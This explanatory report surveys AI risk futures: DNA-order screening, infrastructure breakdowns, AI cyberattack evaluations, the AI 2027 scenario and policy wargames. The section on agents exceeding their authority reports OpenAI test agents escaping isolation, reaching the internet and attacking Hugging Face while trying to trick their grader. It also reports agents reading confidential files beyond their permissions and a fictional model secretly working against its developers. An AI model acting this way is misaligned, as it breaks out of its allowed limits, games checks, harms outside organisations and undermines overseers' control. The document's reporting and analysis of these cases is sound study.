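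Toner would lengthen the buffer with modest delays to open releases and better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do. Governments would use the time to stockpile masks, fund vaccines that work against many viruses, or help utilities improve their computer security. She accepts that this might fail if AI advances very fast or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doubts it would work against an AI system that escapes human control, since people have no experience of adapting to that.

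Her plan depends on defenders moving faster than the technology spreads, and so far they often haven't. America's new rules on DNA orders take effect in stages over 340 days (about 11 months). In recent measurements, the best open models were only about four to seven months behind the closed ones. The comparison is rough, because those tests measured general and cyber abilities rather than biology specifically. Good forecasts would help most here, because a government that sees an ability coming can start writing rules before any model has it.

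### Monitored services and DNA orders

A company can let a billion people use a model without giving anyone its weights, so it can still refuse requests and close accounts. Ordinary users would keep most of the benefits, and a lone attacker's work would be harder.

But rare attackers are hard to pick out. Suppose a detector catches 99 of the 100 attackers in the earlier example and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about a million innocent people, so only about one flagged account in 10,000 would belong to an attacker. The company could investigate every flagged account at great expense, or block them all and shut out many biologists and security researchers. Monitoring also gives companies a record of people's private questions, which governments may demand to see.

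Determined attackers can avoid these services by downloading an open model. If that model were dangerous enough, the remaining option would be to monitor people directly. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones around the neck, with AI checking the recordings. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He barely discusses the system's dangers because he is asking only what preventing catastrophe would require. Whoever ran the system would have the kind of power that supporters of wide access want to prevent anyone from having.

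Screening DNA orders interferes with far fewer people. A supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his company and others do this voluntarily. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win customers from those that don't. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

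On 5 November 2026 the US government took a step in that direction. Federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines from approved suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Experts quoted there welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. It doesn't cover private buyers or machines already in use. It also exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA, which someone could order from several suppliers and join. The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, hasn't received enough money for the job.

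A Senate bill would make all gene-synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to require this so that private buyers' orders are screened too. The rules could also spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers, much as carmakers adopted California's emissions limits.

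AI also weakens screening, because it can help design a sequence that does the same harm as a known toxin but looks different enough that databases of known threats may miss it. Suppliers will need tests that predict what a sequence does. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, one of the experts quoted on the November policy, notes that people can alter existing organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so governments could justify the spending even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen.

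## How could essential infrastructure break down?

Hospital preparations of the kind Gronvall wants would help only if hospitals still had electricity, water and working communications. Governments count these services, along with payments, fuel and transport, as essential infrastructure. A leap in AI capability could help to break them in four ways:

- Criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack them.
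- AI agents could damage them by acting outside their authority, even if nobody intended any harm.
- Many services could fail together because they rely on the same few models, programs or data centres.
- Armed forces or saboteurs could physically destroy data centres or the power supply.

The cause of a breakdown affects how long repairs take. A company can withdraw a faulty update within an hour or two, but replacing a burnt-out building takes far longer. Recovering from an attack can take longer than recovering from an accident, because the attacker may return while engineers are restoring the service.

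### How a failure spreads

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. Voltage on the grid had risen too high, so safety equipment disconnected power stations. Losing those stations pushed the voltage up further, which caused more of them to disconnect.

Other services then failed at different speeds, depending on their batteries and fuel supplies. Electric trains and traffic lights stopped immediately. Phone masts usually have batteries for a few hours, and as these ran down, people could no longer make calls or pay by card. Hospitals switched to diesel generators and postponed routine work. Generators eventually need more diesel, but filling stations can't pump it without electricity, and hospitals can't easily order it without phones. Engineers also need communications to restart a grid, so repairs can become harder as a power cut goes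 on.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal" in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper published in July, Jackson (2026) expects "normal AI accidents" as companies add fast-acting agents to systems that are already this complex. In one of his examples, an agent orders thousands of parts instead of one. A limit on orders per hour would contain the mistake, which could otherwise disrupt the supplier and its other customers.

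### Three breakdowns without AI

| Event | Cause | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, which spread worldwide | About $10 billion in damage | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | A faulty update to security software | 8.5 million Windows computers | 97% were working again after six days |
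| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | A chain reaction of rising voltage | Nearly 60 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |

AI caused none of these breakdowns, but they show how much damage an attack, a shared supplier or an unstable grid can do without it.

The CrowdStrike failure affected less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, according to Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure*, but these included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck. The malware had wiped all but one copy of the data that controlled access to its network, and that copy survived because a power cut had disconnected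 the company's office in Ghana.

### What AI adds to an attack

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control. Britain's AI Security Institute later used the same simulation to compare open and closed models. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

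The simulated company was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no staff or software defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The lack of a penalty matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. In a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders, who could then block the other four. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

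Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system like those that run power stations and waterworks. It got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial controls, so the result didn't show whether it could handle them. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a month later a newer version completed this simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could be due to chance, but Mythos had not completed the industrial simulation before. The institute is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

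Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that AI is already accelerating attacks on water systems and power plants. Business Standard reports that Google has found attackers automating live intrusions. In one campaign against Indian organisations, AI tools cut the time between breaking in and doing damage from days to a few hours, leaving defenders much less time to respond.

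But the number of attacks doesn't yet show a clear break from the past. The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, which relays a Financial Times analysis. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 10,000 cases, a rise of 41%, compared with an average rise of 36% a year from 2020 to 2025. None of the cases the company analysed was a fully automated attack. These figures don't measure the attacks' severity, so they could miss a shift towards hospitals or power plants.

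### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended most of the agents in the test to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

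About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for a way to trick the program that marked their answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how this program worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the program didn't make. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway.

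OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. In late May, one team had noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such warnings.

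The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers were unaffected. The numbers are approximate because the outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI systems to read the records, which they said were often unreliable. Some of the agents' messages were also missing from the data.

On 4 July, before the attack, the agents used an internal software service so heavily that it stopped working, which resembles a small infrastructure failure. An agent at a power or phone company could also disable a shared service by accident. It would probably be less likely than OpenAI's agents to break into other organisations, because OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit software and had reduced their safeguards.

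In another case, an AI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. India's cybersecurity agency also described agents that exceeded their permissions during research and testing and read confidential business records. The organisations concerned learned of this only when the AI providers told them, Business Standard reports. An operator can't stop an agent from doing damage in its network without knowing the agent is there.

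### Many services, few suppliers

Suppose ten hospitals each use a different AI system to schedule operations, and each system fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all ten will practically never fail on the same day. If the hospitals share one system, each still has failures on 1% of days, but they all have them on the same days, so none can take the others' patients.

On 12 November 2026, a Microsoft email failure lasting about 24 hours cut off staff at British hospitals and doctors' surgeries from email and other systems for sharing patient information. Indian airlines also reported problems with their email support. Microsoft found no sign of an attack. Dependence on a few AI models is newer, but when Anthropic switched off two models in June, all their users lost access within hours.

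Data centres also concentrate risk, because one building may run AI systems for many companies. If one of these systems starts causing harm, the operator may struggle to find it among the others. Jackson wants operators to develop ways of stopping a single customer's system without turning off or disconnecting the entire building.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to companies and governments. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

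*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that Amazon Web Services divides each region into at least three zones, physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other, so that if one data centre fails, others can take over its work. This design protects better against a fire or a power cut than against a war, because one attacker can hit several zones. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Iranian strikes took two of the three Emirati zones offline and disrupted banking and payments.

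Many companies recovered quickly. Apps for taxis, deliveries and finance were soon running again, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news site that had also gone offline. The site moved to another AWS region and restored missing data by hand from its own computers.

The buildings fared much worse. In September, AWS said that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its Emirati zones. After the damage in March, it had advised customers in Bahrain to move, and most did so before damage to a second zone in April made the region unavailable, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Most customers of the lost Emirati zone also recovered elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026).

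Those strikes had only local effects, whereas a software fault at AWS the previous October had disrupted services around the world. Physical attacks therefore seem to do narrower but longer-lasting damage. Companies can survive them by keeping copies of their data far away, if there is spare computing power elsewhere. Spare computing power would be harder to find if an enemy hit several regions at once, or if AI systems were already using nearly all of it.

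### When flaws pile up faster than repairs

AI can also put infrastructure under strain by finding software flaws faster than people can fix them. Let $B_0$ be the number of known flaws still waiting for repair, $F$ the number found each week and $R$ the number repaired each week. After $t$ weeks the backlog is

$$B = B_0 + (F - R) \times t$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An organisation starts with 100 unrepaired flaws, and each week it finds 20 more and repairs 20. The backlog stays at 100, and a new flaw waits five weeks to be repaired. Then AI raises the number found to 60 a week, but repairs rise only to 30. After a year the backlog is 1,660 and the wait is 55 weeks. If AI later raises repairs to 70 a week, the backlog shrinks by only ten a week and takes three years to return to 100.

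The danger may be smaller than the backlog suggests, because engineers can repair the worst flaws first and attackers don't know about all of them. The number of old flaws is also limited, so discoveries should eventually slow down. But a flaw counts as repaired in the calculation only once the organisation has installed the fix, and many hospitals and utilities are slow to do that.

Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that Anthropic tried to give defenders time by offering early access to large technology and finance companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. In August, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models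 to find flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Some of the flaws were more than ten years old.

Hurried software fixes can cause failures too. If one fix in a thousand breaks something important, 20 fixes a week cause about one such failure a year, and 70 a week cause three or four. This may already be happening. Adevărul reports that American officials have linked the rush to update software to recent failures at Microsoft, in air-traffic control and at the National Security Agency (NSA).

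Other official accounts are more cautious. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials found no evidence that November's failures were connected or malicious. They said the air-traffic failure occurred during an upgrade of old equipment, and the NSA blamed scheduled maintenance. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, said the week's events were "not a coincidence", but his company profits from fear of attacks. Even without an attacker, the failures could have a common cause, such as a rush of updates, but the public evidence doesn't establish that AI caused any of them.

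### Lasting collapse or repeated disruption?

A breakdown would become a collapse only if essential services stayed down after people had used up their stocks of fuel, food and medicine, and if repair crews also lacked parts, communications or outside help. None of the three precedents came close to meeting these conditions.

Breakdowns can last much longer when equipment is physically destroyed. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, crews needed about 11 months to reconnect the last homes in Puerto Rico, even though the rest of the United States could send equipment and workers. Researchers estimated that nearly 3,000 more people died than normal in the first six months. Large electrical transformers can take years to replace, and an attack that destroyed many of them across several countries would leave far fewer places able to help. AI might make such an attack easier by doing work that would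 otherwise need many skilled people, but the simulations don't show whether it could destroy equipment on that scale.

People can often bypass a failed computer. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers went to the substations and switched the equipment back on by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Maersk's chairman said its staff handled about 80% of normal volume without the usual computers while the company rebuilt its network.

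Separating industrial controls from office computers also helps, though it doesn't always keep a service running. In 2021 criminals attacked the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company had no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, but it shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution.

The evidence therefore points to repeated disruption much more than to lasting collapse. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that AI's boosters and critics agree cyber disruptions will become "a way of life". Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told the Financial Times that the danger was less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. He thinks defenders can win but doesn't expect them to.

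Repeated disruption could still become lasting if each failure came before people had recovered from the last. An organisation that needs ten days to recover can cope with one serious failure a year. With one a month, it would spend about a third of its time recovering, and with one a week it would never fully recover.

The precedents could also become less reassuring, because they come from organisations whose staff still knew how to work without the computers. If a utility replaces those staff with AI and redesigns its systems around it, manual operation may no longer be possible. Jackson wants operators to keep older or manual methods available even where AI is cheaper.

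### Who comes out ahead after the damage?

Jackson argues that a country's success with AI will depend on the benefits left after subtracting the damage from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gets advanced AI later could overtake the first if it limits this damage better. In his illustration, the follower suffers just 5% less damage than the leader.

The value of that 5% depends on how much damage AI does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the follower starts two years after the leader. If the leader suffers damage of 90 a year, it keeps 10. The follower suffers 85.5 and keeps 14.5, so its total overtakes the leader's about six and a half years after the leader started. If the leader's damage is only 20 a year, the follower keeps 81 to the leader's 80 and catches up 162 years after the leader started. If the leader's damage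 is 102 a year, the leader loses 2 every year while the follower gains 3.1.

The argument is strong if AI accidents do almost as much harm as AI does good, and weak if they do much less. It also assumes that the follower eventually gets technology as good as the leader's, and that the leader never learns to reduce the harm from its own accidents. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would reject the first assumption. But a government can protect its water supply without settling that dispute, since the same preparations help against storms and ordinary software faults.

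Private companies may underinvest in these preparations. A water company that trains staff to run its pumps by hand pays the full cost, while hospitals and businesses across the city share the benefit. The water company may also doubt that the effort is worthwhile if a careless power company could still cut off its electricity. Jackson notes that the same problem arose after the September 2001 attacks, when researchers suggested that companies should cooperate to protect infrastructure. He adds that regional or national governments could take the lead.

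## How does one of these futures lead to another?

A blackout or a banking failure would affect what governments did next. If Washington blamed Beijing, the two countries might race harder or go to war, but if both blamed a runaway AI system, they might negotiate. The other futures can also lead to something else. Writers explore these connections by describing one fictional series of events in detail, or by running exercises in which people play officials and decide what to do next.

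### *AI 2027*, step by step

The best-known sequence is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows two fictional AI labs, OpenBrain in the United States and its rival DeepCent in China.

In mid-2026 China is falling behind because it has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its leaders start merging the country's labs into one project under DeepCent and send more than 80% of new chips to a guarded site at a nuclear power plant. Early in 2027 someone in Washington suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers warn that this would ruin a successful company, so he only adds security requirements to its defence contract. Chinese spies then steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The president puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team and orders cyberattacks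 on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

By late summer in *AI 2027*, AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times as fast and DeepCent's ten times as fast. The White House prepares a plan to seize other American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan an attack on Chinese data centres. China, as the weaker side, wants an arms-control treaty, but Washington prefers to extend its lead.

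OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model is secretly working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the press, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers. The committee must decide whether to keep racing or slow down.

If the committee races on, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace agreement that secretly serves the AIs, which later wipe out humanity. If it slows down, the government pools American computing power for OpenBrain, the company builds a system that people can control, and the United States makes a deal with China from a position of strength. Humanity survives, but a small American group holds enormous power. Both endings include an agreement, and the results differ because the AI systems that help negotiate the first one don't obey anyone.

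| Step | What it depends on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China merges its labs | Beijing believes AGI is near and will risk weakening its private companies | Chinese labs still train separate models |
| China steals a leading model | State spies can defeat a lab's security | Unknown, since a successful thief would stay quiet |
| Washington tightens control | Officials see AI as a weapon | Washington has switched off two models and blacklisted their maker, but not because of a theft |
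| Treaty talks fail | Washington trusts its lead more than it trusts inspections | The two countries have announced a dialogue, but no limits on training |
| The committee must race or slow down | AI speeds up research enormously, and no test can prove the model is hostile | AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, but people still direct the research |

The choice at the end depends most on the speed of research. If AI only doubled the pace of research, China could still catch up during a two-month pause, but neither country would be close to a system that could overpower the other.

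In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, with most of their other predictions on track. At a constant 65%, the 30 months from publication to the committee's choice would become about 46, moving the choice to early 2029. But this was a self-assessment, and it covers a year in which hardly any of the scenario's political steps were due. METR's assessment is that progress at Anthropic has also sped up since then. A later date wouldn't refute the original forecast, in which 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI but the median estimates were somewhat later.

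Kokotajlo's group doesn't recommend either ending. In July 2026 it proposed that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and let outsiders see everything except their model weights. The two governments would reach this accord before the crisis, when neither has yet caught its own AI misbehaving.

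Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, which also worries the fictional committee.

### What crisis exercises can show

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people usually play the senior officials who advise the American president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). A facilitator describes a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss their options and recommend a response. In a second turn, the crisis usually gets worse. The exercise takes two hours. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who writes about the series for RAND.

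*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with a similar format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers.

Canada's government co-hosted a one-day workshop in March 2025, where about 30 security officials, researchers and company representatives discussed five futures for 2030, from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. The resulting report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, recommends that if the leading powers won't cooperate yet, other governments should prepare agreements that those powers could join later. The participants didn't have to respond to a crisis, so the workshop is better evidence of what officials worry about than of what they would do.

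The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

None of these exercises can establish how likely an outcome is, and Girven says RAND's aim is to prepare for crises, not to predict them. The groups are small, the organisers write the crisis in advance, and players face no real consequences for a terrible decision. Many players also aren't officials. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, and analysts filled the rest.

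Intelligence Rising has further weaknesses. In at least 25 of its 43 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The players came mainly from America and Europe, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders was largely guesswork. The lessons come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had completed reports on only 17 of the games. The rules also make companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the finding that governments react too late is partly built into the game.

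The exercises are more useful for showing which beliefs change a decision. If players want to confront China when they think it is guilty and work with it when they think it isn't, real officials' choices could also depend on who they blame.

### Does a race bring state control?

A government that expects AI to decide a future war has good reason to protect its labs and then to direct them. The labs may ask for its help because they need money, electricity and protection from spies. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks Washington for help. Over six runs of the game, players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and discussed giving labs access to secret government data (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Such help could lead to government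 control, since a lab that accepts secret data must also accept the government's security rules. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures.

In most games of Intelligence Rising, governments competed through companies they supported. In a large minority, they competed directly, which often required nationalisation or a partnership with a company. This tended to happen late in the game, and American companies in such partnerships often kept the final say over whether to release their most powerful system. American players could rarely nationalise a company outright, partly because the facilitators made them overcome simulated opposition from Congress or the courts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, also predicts that companies will become more like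 defence contractors than state property.

Competition with China does not always lead Washington to tighten its control of AI companies. The Trump administration has cited that competition as a reason to remove rules. When it ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June, it was responding to a report about a jailbreak, not to a Chinese advance. A race may therefore loosen control while officials see AI mainly as an industry, and tighten it once they see AI as a weapon. The same government can do both, as the president in *AI 2027* does within a few weeks.

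### Does one country's takeover prompt another's?

If China merged its labs, Washington might see the merger as a bid for dominance and copy it. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb programme, but he didn't need to take over any companies because the Soviet state already owned the factories.

An earlier AI race did not lead the United States or Britain to nationalise their computer industries. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort with the country's electronics firms to build intelligent computers. The United States and Britain responded the next year with large research programmes. The Japanese project missed its most ambitious goals.

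Players in Two Moonshots also responded to a Chinese state programme by looking for ways to speed up private American labs. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese merger doesn't lead to an American one either. Washington tightens control after the theft, but even then it only makes plans to pool the companies' data centres. The evidence for this link is therefore weak. A foreign takeover seems more likely to prompt spending than a domestic takeover, unless something more alarming also happens. A proven theft could be alarming enough, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that stealing weights or research secrets was among the most common actions in their games.

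### Does a disaster lead to an accord or a crackdown?

What follows an infrastructure breakdown depends heavily on who gets the blame. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war and would require them to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks.

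Players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have started to take over factories. If the United States had already sent warships towards China, it would then need help from the country it had just threatened. Smith and colleagues list some steps that players thought made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. Governments could begin with those during the investigation.

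Both outcomes have happened before. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September countries had adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them. Neither convention limited what anyone could build. Covid-19 also threatened every country, but the United States and China argued over where it came from. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, and the United States did not take part.

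A domestic crackdown can come much faster, because it needs only one government. The United States greatly expanded its surveillance powers within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks. In *AI 2027*, the leak leads to a domestic oversight committee, while foreign leaders, including China's, demand a pause without success. In The Corked Bottle, one of RAND's eight AGI futures, the whole world halts development because of a large AI malfunction. Such a halt would be far more ambitious than anything countries agreed to after Chernobyl.

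The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest real test of whether an AI incident leads to a great-power agreement. Investigators could attribute it to an American company's agents, and nobody died. Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel at a summit about ten weeks later, though they might have done so without the attack. After Chernobyl, too, countries found it much easier to agree to share news of accidents than to agree to stop the activity that caused them.

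### Does wide access make an accord impossible to verify?

Inspectors who watch data centres can't stop people from misusing a dangerous model they have already downloaded. In the European exercises, an open release suddenly changes a government's options. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, although that means admitting its own failure. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appears, and the government loses that leverage.

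Wide access also increases the number of parties that must keep their promises. If each has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 90% with two parties, 60% with ten and 13% with forty.

But the spread of a technology can also bring rivals together. France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War, but neither wanted more nuclear powers, so they negotiated a treaty to prevent this and opened it for signature in 1968. The treaty now has about 190 members, so a large membership doesn't by itself make an agreement impossible to check. An agreement on AI would be harder to check, though, because AI models can be downloaded, unlike the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors look for.

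Wide access would therefore rule out some agreements and make others more attractive. Governments couldn't verify that nobody was running a model already in circulation, but they could cooperate on defence. Players in ten runs of RAND's Viral Uplift scenario had to deal with a pandemic from an AI-designed virus while states and other groups tried to acquire similar weapons. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026). They ranked better detection of outbreaks as the top capability, which would help whichever approach was right and wouldn't require controlling every copy of a model.

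### What would the losing side do?

In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from completing transformative AI. The attackers feared the winner would dominate them for good. An attack on data centres or power supplies would turn a race into an infrastructure breakdown. In roughly a third of the most recent games, China used force against Taiwan, mainly because of its chip factories. Losing those factories slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

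Real governments have been more restrained. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it. An AI lead might frighten a rival more than China's bomb frightened the United States, but both countries now have nuclear weapons.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that an accord should guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments, whoever built transformative AI first. A state that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to attack. But it would be hard to make the winner keep this promise once it was strong enough to break it.

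Accords could also turn back into races. Players agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke the agreement, usually when they still had a strong research programme of their own. American elections that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican also tended to damage trust, though this may have more to do with how the players imagined Republicans. In nearly every game, facilitators offered the team about to release transformative AI a chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. OpenAI and Anthropic did delay work on new models in 2026, so the games may underestimate developers' willingness to wait. However, a team about to win has the most to lose by waiting, and neither company thought it was that close.

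### Early signs

| Link | Early sign | Seen by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A race leads to state control | Officials work inside labs, or contracts let them decide what a lab trains | Partly: Anthropic has assigned staff to work with government evaluators, but labs still decide what to train |
| One takeover prompts another | Rival labs start sharing chips and weights on government orders | No public sign |
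| A disaster leads to an accord | Both governments accept the same account of the cause | Untested, though an incident channel exists |
| A disaster leads to a crackdown or conflict | Leaders name a culprit before investigators do | Washington has accused Chinese models of a role in cyberattacks, but no disaster has followed |
| Wide access weakens an accord | An open model gains an ability that negotiators hoped to restrict | The best open models have trailed closed ones by about four to seven months |
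| A race leads to attacks on infrastructure | States threaten each other's data centres, or disperse and fortify their own | Iran hit data centres in the Gulf, but during an ordinary war |
| An accord leads back to a race | A party refuses an inspection, or a new leader rejects the deal | No: there is no limit on training to break |
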